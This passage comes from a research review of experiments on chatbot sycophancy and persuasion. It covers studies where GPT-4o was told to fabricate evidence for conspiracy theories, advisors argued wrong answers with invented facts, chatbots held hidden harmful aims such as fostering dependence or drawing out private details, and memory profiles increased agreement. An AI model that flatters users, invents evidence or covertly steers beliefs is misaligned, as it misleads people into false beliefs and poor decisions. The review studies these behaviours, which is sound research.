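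The participant then talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims and explained that the trails people often see in the sky are contrails, or condensation left by aircraft. The participant's confidence fell to 10%.

This was an extreme case, since the average rise with the standard model was 11.9 points. The conversation resembles a short delusional spiral, but the model was following an instruction to promote the theory. It would have kept arguing for chemtrails even if the participant had begun to doubt them, whereas a purely sycophantic chatbot would have started agreeing with the doubts.

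Everyone who talked to a model that argued for a false claim received a similar correction. The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the jailbroken experiment, to 5.8 points below the starting level, and by 15.4 points with the standard model, to 3.2 points below it.

The conditions for correction were unusually good. Participants first read that the chatbot might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. The correcting model had the full transcript, including the promoting model's instructions, so it could address each false claim within minutes. Someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment would probably get no such warning and might act on the belief before anyone challenged it.

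### Requiring the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let the model invent evidence and told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of the promoting model's claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its effect on belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective.

The drop in false claims is also evidence about whether the model could recognize them as false. If they had all been confabulations, an instruction to be truthful should have made little difference, because the model could not have identified which claims to drop. Costello and colleagues conclude that its deception was at least partly "volitional". A more cautious reading is that the instruction led the model to choose safer and more familiar claims, without necessarily representing every discarded claim as false.

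Persuasion fell partly because the model sometimes failed to argue its side. An earlier version of the paper, covering only these three experiments, reports that the truthful model did not really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. It often began by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it presented accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points on average.

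In the earlier version, belief rose by 4.8 points on average across all conversations. If 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, the other 85% must have raised it by about 8. The paper describes a 67% reduction in the effect of these conversations compared with the standard model, but 8 points is about 67% of the standard model's 11.9, so that figure appears to be the share that remained. By this estimate, about half of the total fall in the effect came from the model failing to promote the theory, and half from weaker persuasion when it did.

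Some of the persuasion that remained was probably paltering. The model could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true statements to imply something false. To take a made-up example, a chatbot defending the chemtrail theory could truthfully say that aircraft have released chemicals to make rain, and leave the listener to draw the wrong conclusion. The truthful sycophant in Chandra's model misled its users in a similar way.

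The evidence for paltering is indirect. When the model promoted a theory, belief still rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 13.4 points with the jailbroken model, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 with the truthful one. The theories in these conversations may have had more truth behind them, in which case the model needed less trickery. Either way, a fact-checker looking only for false statements would have found few in these conversations.

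### Newer models and public sharing

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 with their developers' usual safeguards. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and the people it was supposed to persuade came to believe them less. Across the models as a whole, Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth.

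GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model will not necessarily follow an instruction to mislead, although OpenAI's older GPT-4o almost always did. But this result, like the refusals Dementaviciute and colleagues found, concerns explicit requests to mislead, not a user's own mistaken beliefs.

The earlier version of the paper expresses the danger as a product:

P(deceives) = P(acts deceptively) × P(persuades, given that it acts deceptively)

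This closely resembles the interaction term in the equation for harm, because persuasive skill causes no harm through deception if the model never deceives. In these experiments, the instructions pushed GPT-4o's probability of deceptive action close to 1, so the results mainly measure how persuasive it was when it deceived. They do not measure how often a chatbot invents evidence for a conspiracy theory without being told to. If standard GPT-4o did so in one conversation in 100 and was just as persuasive in those conversations, the average effect across all conversations would be only about 0.12 points.

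The fourth experiment also examined what people would tell others. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models rated each post's stance, from 0 for strongly against the theory to 100 for strongly in favour. The researchers combined the two ratings as

score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing / 100

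A post with a stance of 80 and a 60% likelihood of sharing would score 18, while an equally strong post against the theory would score −18. Debunking shifted these scores strongly against the theories, but promotion had little effect. People could therefore become more inclined to believe a theory without becoming much more willing to defend it in public. This is reassuring about the spread of misinformation, but less so about private decisions, such as whether to stop taking a drug, which people don't have to justify to an audience.

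### An assistant that is wrong every time

Each person in these experiments had only one conversation with a misleading chatbot. With more experience, they might have learned to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, one correct.

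Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The researchers told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

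The first two experiments used a fifth question that participants were unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of people who switched after talking to GPT-4.5:

| Fifth question | Told correct answers? | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor always wrong before |
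|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Feedback made people much more cautious, but most of those who were unsure still followed an advisor they knew had been wrong every time.

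For comparison, Jones and colleagues estimated how many people would switch by chance. They put the chance of switching at (1 − c)/2, where c is a person's confidence in an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives about 40% for the unsure participants and 3% for the confident ones, so the 48% in the last row is more striking than the 61% in the first.

Participants noticed some of the errors but did not act on them. In the second experiment, they received no feedback but still judged that the advisor with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others. Yet they did not rely less on an advisor that was always wrong. Even participants who received feedback could not tell whether a bad advisor was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

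#### What argument adds to a false answer

In another version of the third experiment, the chatbot stated that a particular answer was correct without arguing for it. This wrong "hint" led 17% of people to abandon their confident, correct answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Both groups were given the same kind of falsehood, so the extra 25 percentage points came from whatever a conversation adds to a bare assertion.

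This comes close to showing the proposed interaction for false claims. Persuasive argument can mislead people about a question only when the answer it supports is wrong. But the comparison does not test sycophancy, because the advisor contradicted the participant. A conversation also differs from a hint in length, attention and the chance to ask questions, so the 25 points do not measure eloquence alone.

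Across the four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant would switch were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for features of the participant's first message. The experiments did not randomly assign flattery, however, so the models may have flattered people who already seemed persuadable. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5 was still highly persuasive while using it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

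The models rarely relied on paltering when they were free to lie. They made false statements in 94% of conversations where they defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% of those where they defended a right one. Of all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisors, 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. Paltering may therefore be mainly a fallback for models that are told to mislead but cannot lie.

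#### Who resisted, and whom people trusted

People who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. Pooling the data, Jones and colleagues estimated that true answers had an advantage over false ones of about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident, and 17 points when they were 90% confident. People are therefore least protected when they are unsure, which is also when they are most likely to ask a chatbot. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise did not help people resist persuasion, though those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat less easily persuaded.

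In the fourth experiment, participants received feedback and talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant. GPT-5 persuaded them in 83% of all conversations, and human advisors did so in 65%. After four correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the fifth question, compared with 55% when it had been right only half the time. A good record made no clear difference to how often human advisors persuaded people.

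OpenAI predicted in 2023 that users who found a model reliable would trust it even where they could not spot its mistakes. The fourth experiment partly supports this, since GPT-5 was wrong on about half of the final questions and a good record made people more likely to follow it. But trust was high from the first conversation and did not clearly rise with experience. A good record seems mostly to have kept people from losing the trust they already had.

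The participants had no financial reason to get the answers right, and most were undergraduates taking part in a single session. Outside an experiment, people may rarely get the quick, clear feedback that made participants more cautious.

### Why lies mattered for conspiracies but not for policies

Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information about policy issues did not make it more persuasive. But requiring GPT-4o to tell the truth removed about two-thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed how often the model made false claims, whereas the truth requirement cut the share of false claims by about 17 percentage points.

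The truth requirement also led the model to abandon its side in some conversations, which accounts for about half of the lost persuasion by the calculation above. That half reflects what the model would argue, and is a poor measure of how well invented evidence persuades.

The rest is probably because false theories have little good evidence behind them, so invented claims can add more to the case than they can on policy issues. Under the truth requirement, the model seems to have replaced false claims with true ones that supported the theory less well, rather than simply making fewer claims. It averaged 12.0 substantive claims per conversation, counting both promotion and debunking, compared with 12.6 for the standard model.

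Research on debunking supports the same conclusion. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. Debunking still worked when the chatbot's replies were half as long, when participants knew that its goal was to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. If people are persuaded mainly by relevant evidence, a model promoting a false theory needs to invent evidence or make true facts look more significant than they are.

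The researchers recruited separate samples for the standard and truthful models instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other, which weakens the comparison. Participants in the truthful experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The instruction to be truthful may also have made the model sound more hesitant. But debunking worked about equally well in both experiments, so the whole difference probably isn't explained by a sample that was harder to persuade in general or a model that argued less persuasively in general.

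## Experiments with agreeable chatbots, with and without a persuasive aim

In the experiments on conspiracy theories and wrong answers, researchers told each chatbot which side to argue for. A sycophantic chatbot instead adopts the user's view, usually without being told to persuade anyone. If this agreement alone causes most of the harm, the rival view is right and persuasive skill matters little.

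### Agreement alone

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and co-authors at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test the effects of such agreement.

Two of the experiments used scenarios from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was to blame in a quarrel. Participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a version that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other half used one that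 did not.

Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the effect of the endorsing replies compared with the disapproving ones:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, warm or neutral wording | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
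| Scenarios, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsing ones. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues suggest as one reason for the effect.

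Cheng and her co-authors left a neutral group out of their experiments because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. In the live chats, people rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 on average after the chatbot endorsed them, and about 4.2 after it disapproved. Without a neutral group, the gap could mean that endorsement raised people's confidence, that criticism lowered it, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* does include a neutral chatbot, with the same instructions on tone as the agreeable one. The live chats also had no independent judgment of who was at fault, so some of the people who came away more confident may have been right.

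### What "49% more often" means

According to the summary of Cheng's paper, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a relative increase, so if people endorsed 39 actions in 100, the models would endorse about 58.

The paper's chart shows that the 49% figure is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%. The Decoder reads the chart the same way and puts individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and the models endorsed 51%. Stanford (2026) describes the 49% in its news report as an average over these two sets of questions. Since one cannot calculate a relative increase over zero, an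 average that includes the Reddit posts has to be in points. On the general questions, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

The gap may look larger here than it would in ordinary life, for two reasons. The rates count only replies that clearly took a side, and a typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 general questions. An earlier version of the paper also explains that the human answers came from professional advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, and both may be blunter than a friend would be. But the researchers tried other baselines for the Reddit posts, including the judgements of paid online workers, and report that the result held.

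### Warm wording and plain wording

To test whether a friendly manner made the endorsing replies more convincing, Cheng's team wrote each reply in the first scenario experiment in two styles, one warm, informal and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect, alone or in combination with endorsement, on how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in a call reported by Fortune (2026), "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions."

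This result favours the rival view, at least on charm. If a warm manner made flattery more dangerous, endorsement should have had a larger effect in the warm replies. Warmth and endorsement interacted significantly only on moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity), which they raised less together than their separate effects would predict.

However, persuasive skill includes more than a pleasant tone. The plain replies were still competently written by a language model, and the experiment did not vary the strength of their arguments or the amount of evidence. For example, a chatbot that endorses stopping a drug could change its argument by adding an invented clinical trial while keeping the same tone.

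Credibility could also matter. In the second scenario experiment from the same research, endorsement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. That fits OpenAI's argument that mistakes become more dangerous when a model seems trustworthy. But the researchers measured this perception instead of assigning it, and people may have called an adviser objective because it had taken their side. The researchers did assign the stated source of a reply, telling some readers that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Endorsement worked equally well in both groups, even though readers trusted the supposed human more.

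*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Its chatbot either adapted to the user's position or kept a balanced one, and used either complimentary or neutral language. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), agreement without flattery raised trust in the chatbot but hardly changed people's attitudes to self-driving cars. Agreement may therefore affect users' views of their own conduct differently from their views of public issues.

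### Agreement through the choice of examples

A chatbot can also support a user's belief by choosing which facts to show her, without expressing approval. Batista and Griffiths, whose mathematical model of this process appeared earlier, tested it on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule and has to work out the rule.

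Participants first saw the sequence 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so people learn nothing from it about which is correct, though it feels like confirmation.

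The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in each of five groups:

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, but with enthusiastic praise for the user | 11.8% |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no instruction to agree or praise | 5.9% |

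People using standard GPT-5.1 (last row) did about as badly as those using the version that deliberately confirmed their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. Contradicting the guess helped less than one might expect. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up by the same amount each time", so a player can replace one wrong guess with another that is only slightly broader.

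With about 100 people in each group, the differences between the bottom three rows could be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Even if all the missing people had failed, about a quarter of the random group would have found the rule. It is harder to tell whether standard GPT-5.1 was being sycophantic. It may have offered matching sequences because that is a common way to run a guessing game, not because training had rewarded it for pleasing users.

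The confirming chatbot showed only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it misled people without making a false statement, like the truthful flatterer in Chandra's model. It also did not need eloquence, so this kind of harm would not require persuasive skill.

### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who had no chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 standard problems in economics and psychology. Examples included how to divide savings, how much tax someone owes, and how much money to share with a stranger. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned.

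Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made some final choices immediately and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot had either a basic prompt meant to imitate ordinary ChatGPT or the same prompt with an instruction to help the person feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. In the more sycophantic version, these figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

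Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization, the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose some people lean towards sending a stranger a lot of money and others towards sending little. If a chatbot reinforces both leanings, the first group should send more, the second less, and the gap should grow.

The ordinary chatbot instead reduced polarization. Compared with having no conversation, it lowered the choices of people leaning towards the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning towards the lower option by 0.103. The gap between them therefore shrank by 0.216, about a fifth of its original size. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 problems, and moral problems did not differ significantly from the rest. Only one problem, about how much to pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant increase in polarization.

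With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.033, which could be due to chance. The extra sycophancy cancelled most of the moderating effect, but it didn't leave people more polarized than they would have been without a chatbot. The amount of one-sided argument predicted these effects best, followed by the amount of agreement and then flattery. This fits the finding by Cheng's team that the content of a reply matters more than its tone.

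The researchers had also asked 249 experts to predict the results, and 82% expected ordinary chatbot advice to increase polarization. Only six expected the chatbot to reduce polarization and more sycophancy to work against the reduction.

#### Why it moderated them

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it also supplied information. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons for the other, so even a few opposing points may be new to her. In problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that it did not merely make people's choices more random. The extra time people spent thinking does not seem to explain the result either, since the effect was no larger in problems that took longer.

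This suggests that b could be negative in the equation for harm, H = aT + bP + cTP. A more capable model may persuade people of true things they had missed, which can outweigh a moderate tendency to agree. The experiment also randomly assigned conversations to GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 moderated people's views slightly more, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The interaction claim could still be true if a stronger model did more damage once its sycophancy became severe.

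Both chatbots made people more certain of their decisions. The more sycophantic one raised certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. A user can therefore become overconfident without becoming more extreme. Overconfidence is closer than polarization to the harm at issue in a delusional spiral.

#### Reconciling the two sets of results

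Cheng's participants became more convinced after a chatbot agreed with them, while Conlon and Schwardmann's moved away from their initial leanings after getting advice. Part of the difference is that the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared endorsement with disapproval, and disapproval will make people less sure of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary advice with no advice. When they compared more sycophancy with less, they too found that sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leanings.

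The topic of the conversation also matters. Few people's self-respect depends on how they divide a budget between two goods, but someone who asks whether she wronged her sister may badly want to hear that she did not. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is involved. The moral problems in their experiment concerned matters such as charity and fairness, not the participants' own past behaviour.

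The two teams also disagree about whether users want sycophancy. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Both teams' findings can be true if people prefer agreement to criticism but find that ordinary chatbots already agree enough.

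To see whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend. This counts against the view that sycophancy will fade by itself as models improve, at least for decisions of this kind.

### When the chatbot takes a side

A chatbot that argues for its own position can still flatter the person it is arguing with. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied this in spoken conversations about feminism between GPT-4o and people in the UK. Before and after the conversation, participants rated whether feminism has gone not far enough (0) or too far (10).

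The experiment had 616 participants in four groups. In the non-directive group, the model had no assigned position. In the two directive groups, the researchers told the model to maintain an assigned position if it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade. One group's model was assigned the position that feminism has not gone far enough, and the other's that it has gone too far. People in the control group recorded their own views aloud without talking to a model. Conversations lasted about ten minutes and allowed interruptions, as phone calls do.

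| Model's position | Change in opinion compared with control (0 to 10 scale) | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| None assigned | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |

Each version moved opinion, and the two directive versions moved it towards their assigned sides. The model with no assigned position also moved people towards "not far enough", with a larger effect on those who initially disagreed. A chatbot that only echoed its users would instead have strengthened whatever view each of them held. As in the decision experiment, a model can flatter almost everyone and still move people away from their initial positions.

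The model argued much better for one side than for the other. When defending "not far enough", it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and usually answered users' reasons, whether or not the users agreed with it. When defending "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations and addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed. Participants found the two versions about equally persuasive, although one had moved opinion more than twice as far. The "poker face" in the title refers to how the conversation stayed smooth and approving even when the argument was weak.

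#### Sycophancy and the feeling of agreement

The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge from each transcript whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic, meaning that it had protected the user's opinion from real challenge, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement until it had no force. They then compared the sycophantic conversations with the rest, but did not assign sycophancy themselves.

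Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (a difference of −0.05 points). But people who had sycophantic conversations felt more positive, found the model more persuasive and thought it was closer to their own views ("perceived alignment").

Sycophancy raised perceived alignment more when the model was defending a position than when it had none, by an additional 4.23 points in the "not far enough" group and 3.80 in the "too far" group. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that flattery made up for the disagreement, so that users felt the model was on their side while it argued against them. If so, sycophancy could make persuasion more covert without making it more effective. Carroll's team described covertness as one of four dimensions of manipulation, so this would count towards manipulation on some definitions.

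The researchers analysed 452 conversations across the three groups. If the groups were about equal in size, a sycophancy rate of 98.2% leaves only about three non-sycophantic conversations in the non-directive group, so the estimated interaction depends on how those few people happened to feel.

The absence of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 40 conversations in the whole experiment were not sycophantic, and the margin of error around the estimate is about half a point in each direction, which is larger than the entire effect of the "too far" model. The test also appears to measure whether sycophantic conversations moved people towards one end of the scale. If sycophancy helped the model to persuade in both directions, the effects would partly cancel out. A better test would measure whether sycophancy increased movement towards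 the model's own side.

Jones's team did find a link between flattery and persuasion, but they did not experimentally vary flattery either. Both results are therefore compatible with flattery helping persuasion, hindering it or making no difference.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot argues openly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o an aim it did not disclose. The 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with the chatbot for five to ten exchanges.

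Some of the hidden aims were harmful, such as encouraging users to rely on the model emotionally, pushing sponsored products, drawing out private details, treating overwork as normal or promoting a particular worldview. Each harmful aim had a prosocial counterpart, for example encouraging the user to seek support from other people. Other participants talked to a model with no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the model had a profile of the user that included values and personality traits.

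Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100. The table shows the average movement in the direction of the hidden aim:

| Hidden aim | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |

When the chatbot had no hidden aim, average shifts were small, at 3.45 points without a profile and −0.50 points with one. The profile made no significant difference, which is consistent with the small effect of personalization in the much larger political experiments.

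Shen and colleagues point out that people may have already agreed with most of the prosocial statements, which left little room to persuade them further, so the success of the harmful aims does not necessarily show that harm is persuasive. Someone who already believes that friends matter cannot become much more convinced of it, but a chatbot can still talk her into relying on the chatbot a little more.

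This is the clearest case of manipulation among the experiments in this section, because the influence was hidden, served someone else's interests, and changed beliefs. Even the trickery account could apply, because the researchers who wrote the prompts supplied the intent. But because the aim was planted deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary sycophancy turns into manipulation. The researchers also did not vary how much the model agreed with the user. A model prompted to make users depend on it might well flatter them, but the design cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of the model's other tactics.

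The researchers also asked four models to predict from the transcripts how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.4 to 0.5, and giving the models information about the person hardly improved them. Predictions at this level are imprecise, but developers can still train models on such predictions, as Hackenburg's team did when it built a reward model for persuasion.

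### What memory adds

Personal information seems to add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, but it may make the chatbot more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries.

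The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice from the same Reddit forum and checked whether each reply indicated that the poster had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with one student's conversation history, with a short memory profile made from that history, or with an artificial conversation.

For three of the models, memory profiles increased agreement the most: by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile but became 25% more agreeable with the full history. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. The effect therefore depends on the model, and a developer can apparently avoid it.

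Knowledge of the person cannot explain all of the increase. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, even after the artificial conversation. Any long conversation may make some models more agreeable. This would matter for delusional spirals, which by definition take many messages.

Jain's team also examined whether models explained politics from the user's point of view. Students compared explanations written with and without their history. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A model's ability to infer a user's views does increase this form of sycophancy, so a more perceptive model could slant its explanations to suit someone who had never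 stated her politics.

Later work looks at the memory systems themselves, which usually extract short notes from past conversations, retrieve the relevant ones and insert them into a new conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three such systems across five models and finds that they increase sycophancy more than the plain chat history does. Much of the increase comes from extraction, plausibly because a short note keeps the user's opinion but drops the doubts and corrections that surrounded it. For example, a system might record "Thinks her blood-pressure drug is unnecessary" but omit the chatbot's explanation of why she still needed it.

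Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph description of the user, with no earlier messages, was enough to increase inappropriate agreement. An assistant with memory is in much the same position when it loads a user's profile and receives the first question of a new conversation.

A model with memory can also confabulate about past events. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, distinguishes three types of agreement: agreeing with a user's false facts, agreeing with her exaggerated values, and confirming a past event that is not in the model's memory. In the earlier example, the woman might say that the chatbot told her last month she could stop the drug, and it might agree that it had. That reply would be both sycophantic and confabulated, and it would make her plan seem supported by advice that she never received.

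All of these memory studies measured what models wrote, not how it affected readers. They support a link between a model's knowledge of the user and T, its tendency to back falsehoods. No study has tested whether agreement based on a user's own history is also more convincing to that user.

### What a full test would need

None of the experiments with human participants assigned both agreement and persuasive aim or skill in a way that could measure their interaction:

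| Experiment | Agreement | Persuasive aim or skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Assigned (endorse or disapprove) | Not varied, only warmth of wording |
| Batista and Griffiths | Assigned (through examples or praise) | Not varied |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Assigned (ordinary or stronger) | Older or newer model, with no aim to persuade |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Observed in transcripts | Assigned (one of two positions, or none) |
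| Shen and colleagues | Not varied | Assigned (hidden aim or none) |

Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to isolating the effect of persuasive skill, because they randomly combined two levels of sycophancy with two models. But a newer model differs from an older one in accuracy, style and much else, so a difference in their results could not be attributed to persuasive skill alone.

A full test could apply the four-group design described at the start to people who lean towards a false answer to a factual question. The agreeable chatbots would endorse that answer, and the neutral ones would set out both sides. The plain versions would reply in a sentence or two, and the persuasive ones would give detailed arguments and evidence. A fifth group with no chatbot would show whether any of the four left people worse off than getting no advice.

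Isolating the effect of agreement would be difficult, because instructing a chatbot to be sycophantic also changes other behavior. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire that scores uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. When it compared chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, users saw very large differences in agreement and obsequiousness (2.17 and 1.85 standard deviations) and a smaller one in excitement (0.46). An experiment on agreement would therefore have to hold obsequiousness and excitement steady. Researchers would also need to check that users saw the neutral chatbot as neutral, because Cheng's readers often mistook neutrality for approval, and they could use the same questionnaire to do so.

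The experiment should measure confidence in the false answer and a decision with real consequences, not just a rating of agreement. Memory could be a third factor, but that would double the number of groups.

Beliefs in Shen's experiment varied by about 22 points from person to person. With that much variation, the test would need about 240 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 8 points, the size in the made-up example at the start. That is fewer people in total than Shen's team recruited. To have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 4 points, it would need about 950 people per group, or 3,800 in all, which is still a small fraction of the number who took part in the political persuasion experiments.

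## Measurements of everyday use and developers' own tests

In most of the experiments, researchers told a chatbot to agree, mislead or persuade. These experiments cannot show how often a chatbot uses persuasive arguments to support a user's mistake without being told to. Audits of ordinary conversations and developers' safety tests give some idea of this.

### Persuasion without instructions

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday advice from chatbots. They took 40 popular questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. In every conversation, a language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or correcting the chatbot. The five models that answered were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. The researchers ran each combination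 of question, style and model once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which made 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using an existing list of 40 techniques. Of the 7,657 replies written with minimal instructions, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (stressing one side of the facts), in 34.3%. Among the top Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. Negative emotion and personal testimony were more common in the Reddit comments than in the replies.

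The figure of almost 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the list counts giving reasons, citing evidence and encouraging someone as persuasion. A good doctor's advice would qualify too. Chatbot replies also tend to be long, which leaves more room for techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a reply containing a technique does not necessarily persuade anyone. They did not measure whether the evidence was true or whether the user was mistaken, so the audit shows that chatbots routinely use persuasive techniques but not whether they use them to argue for falsehoods.

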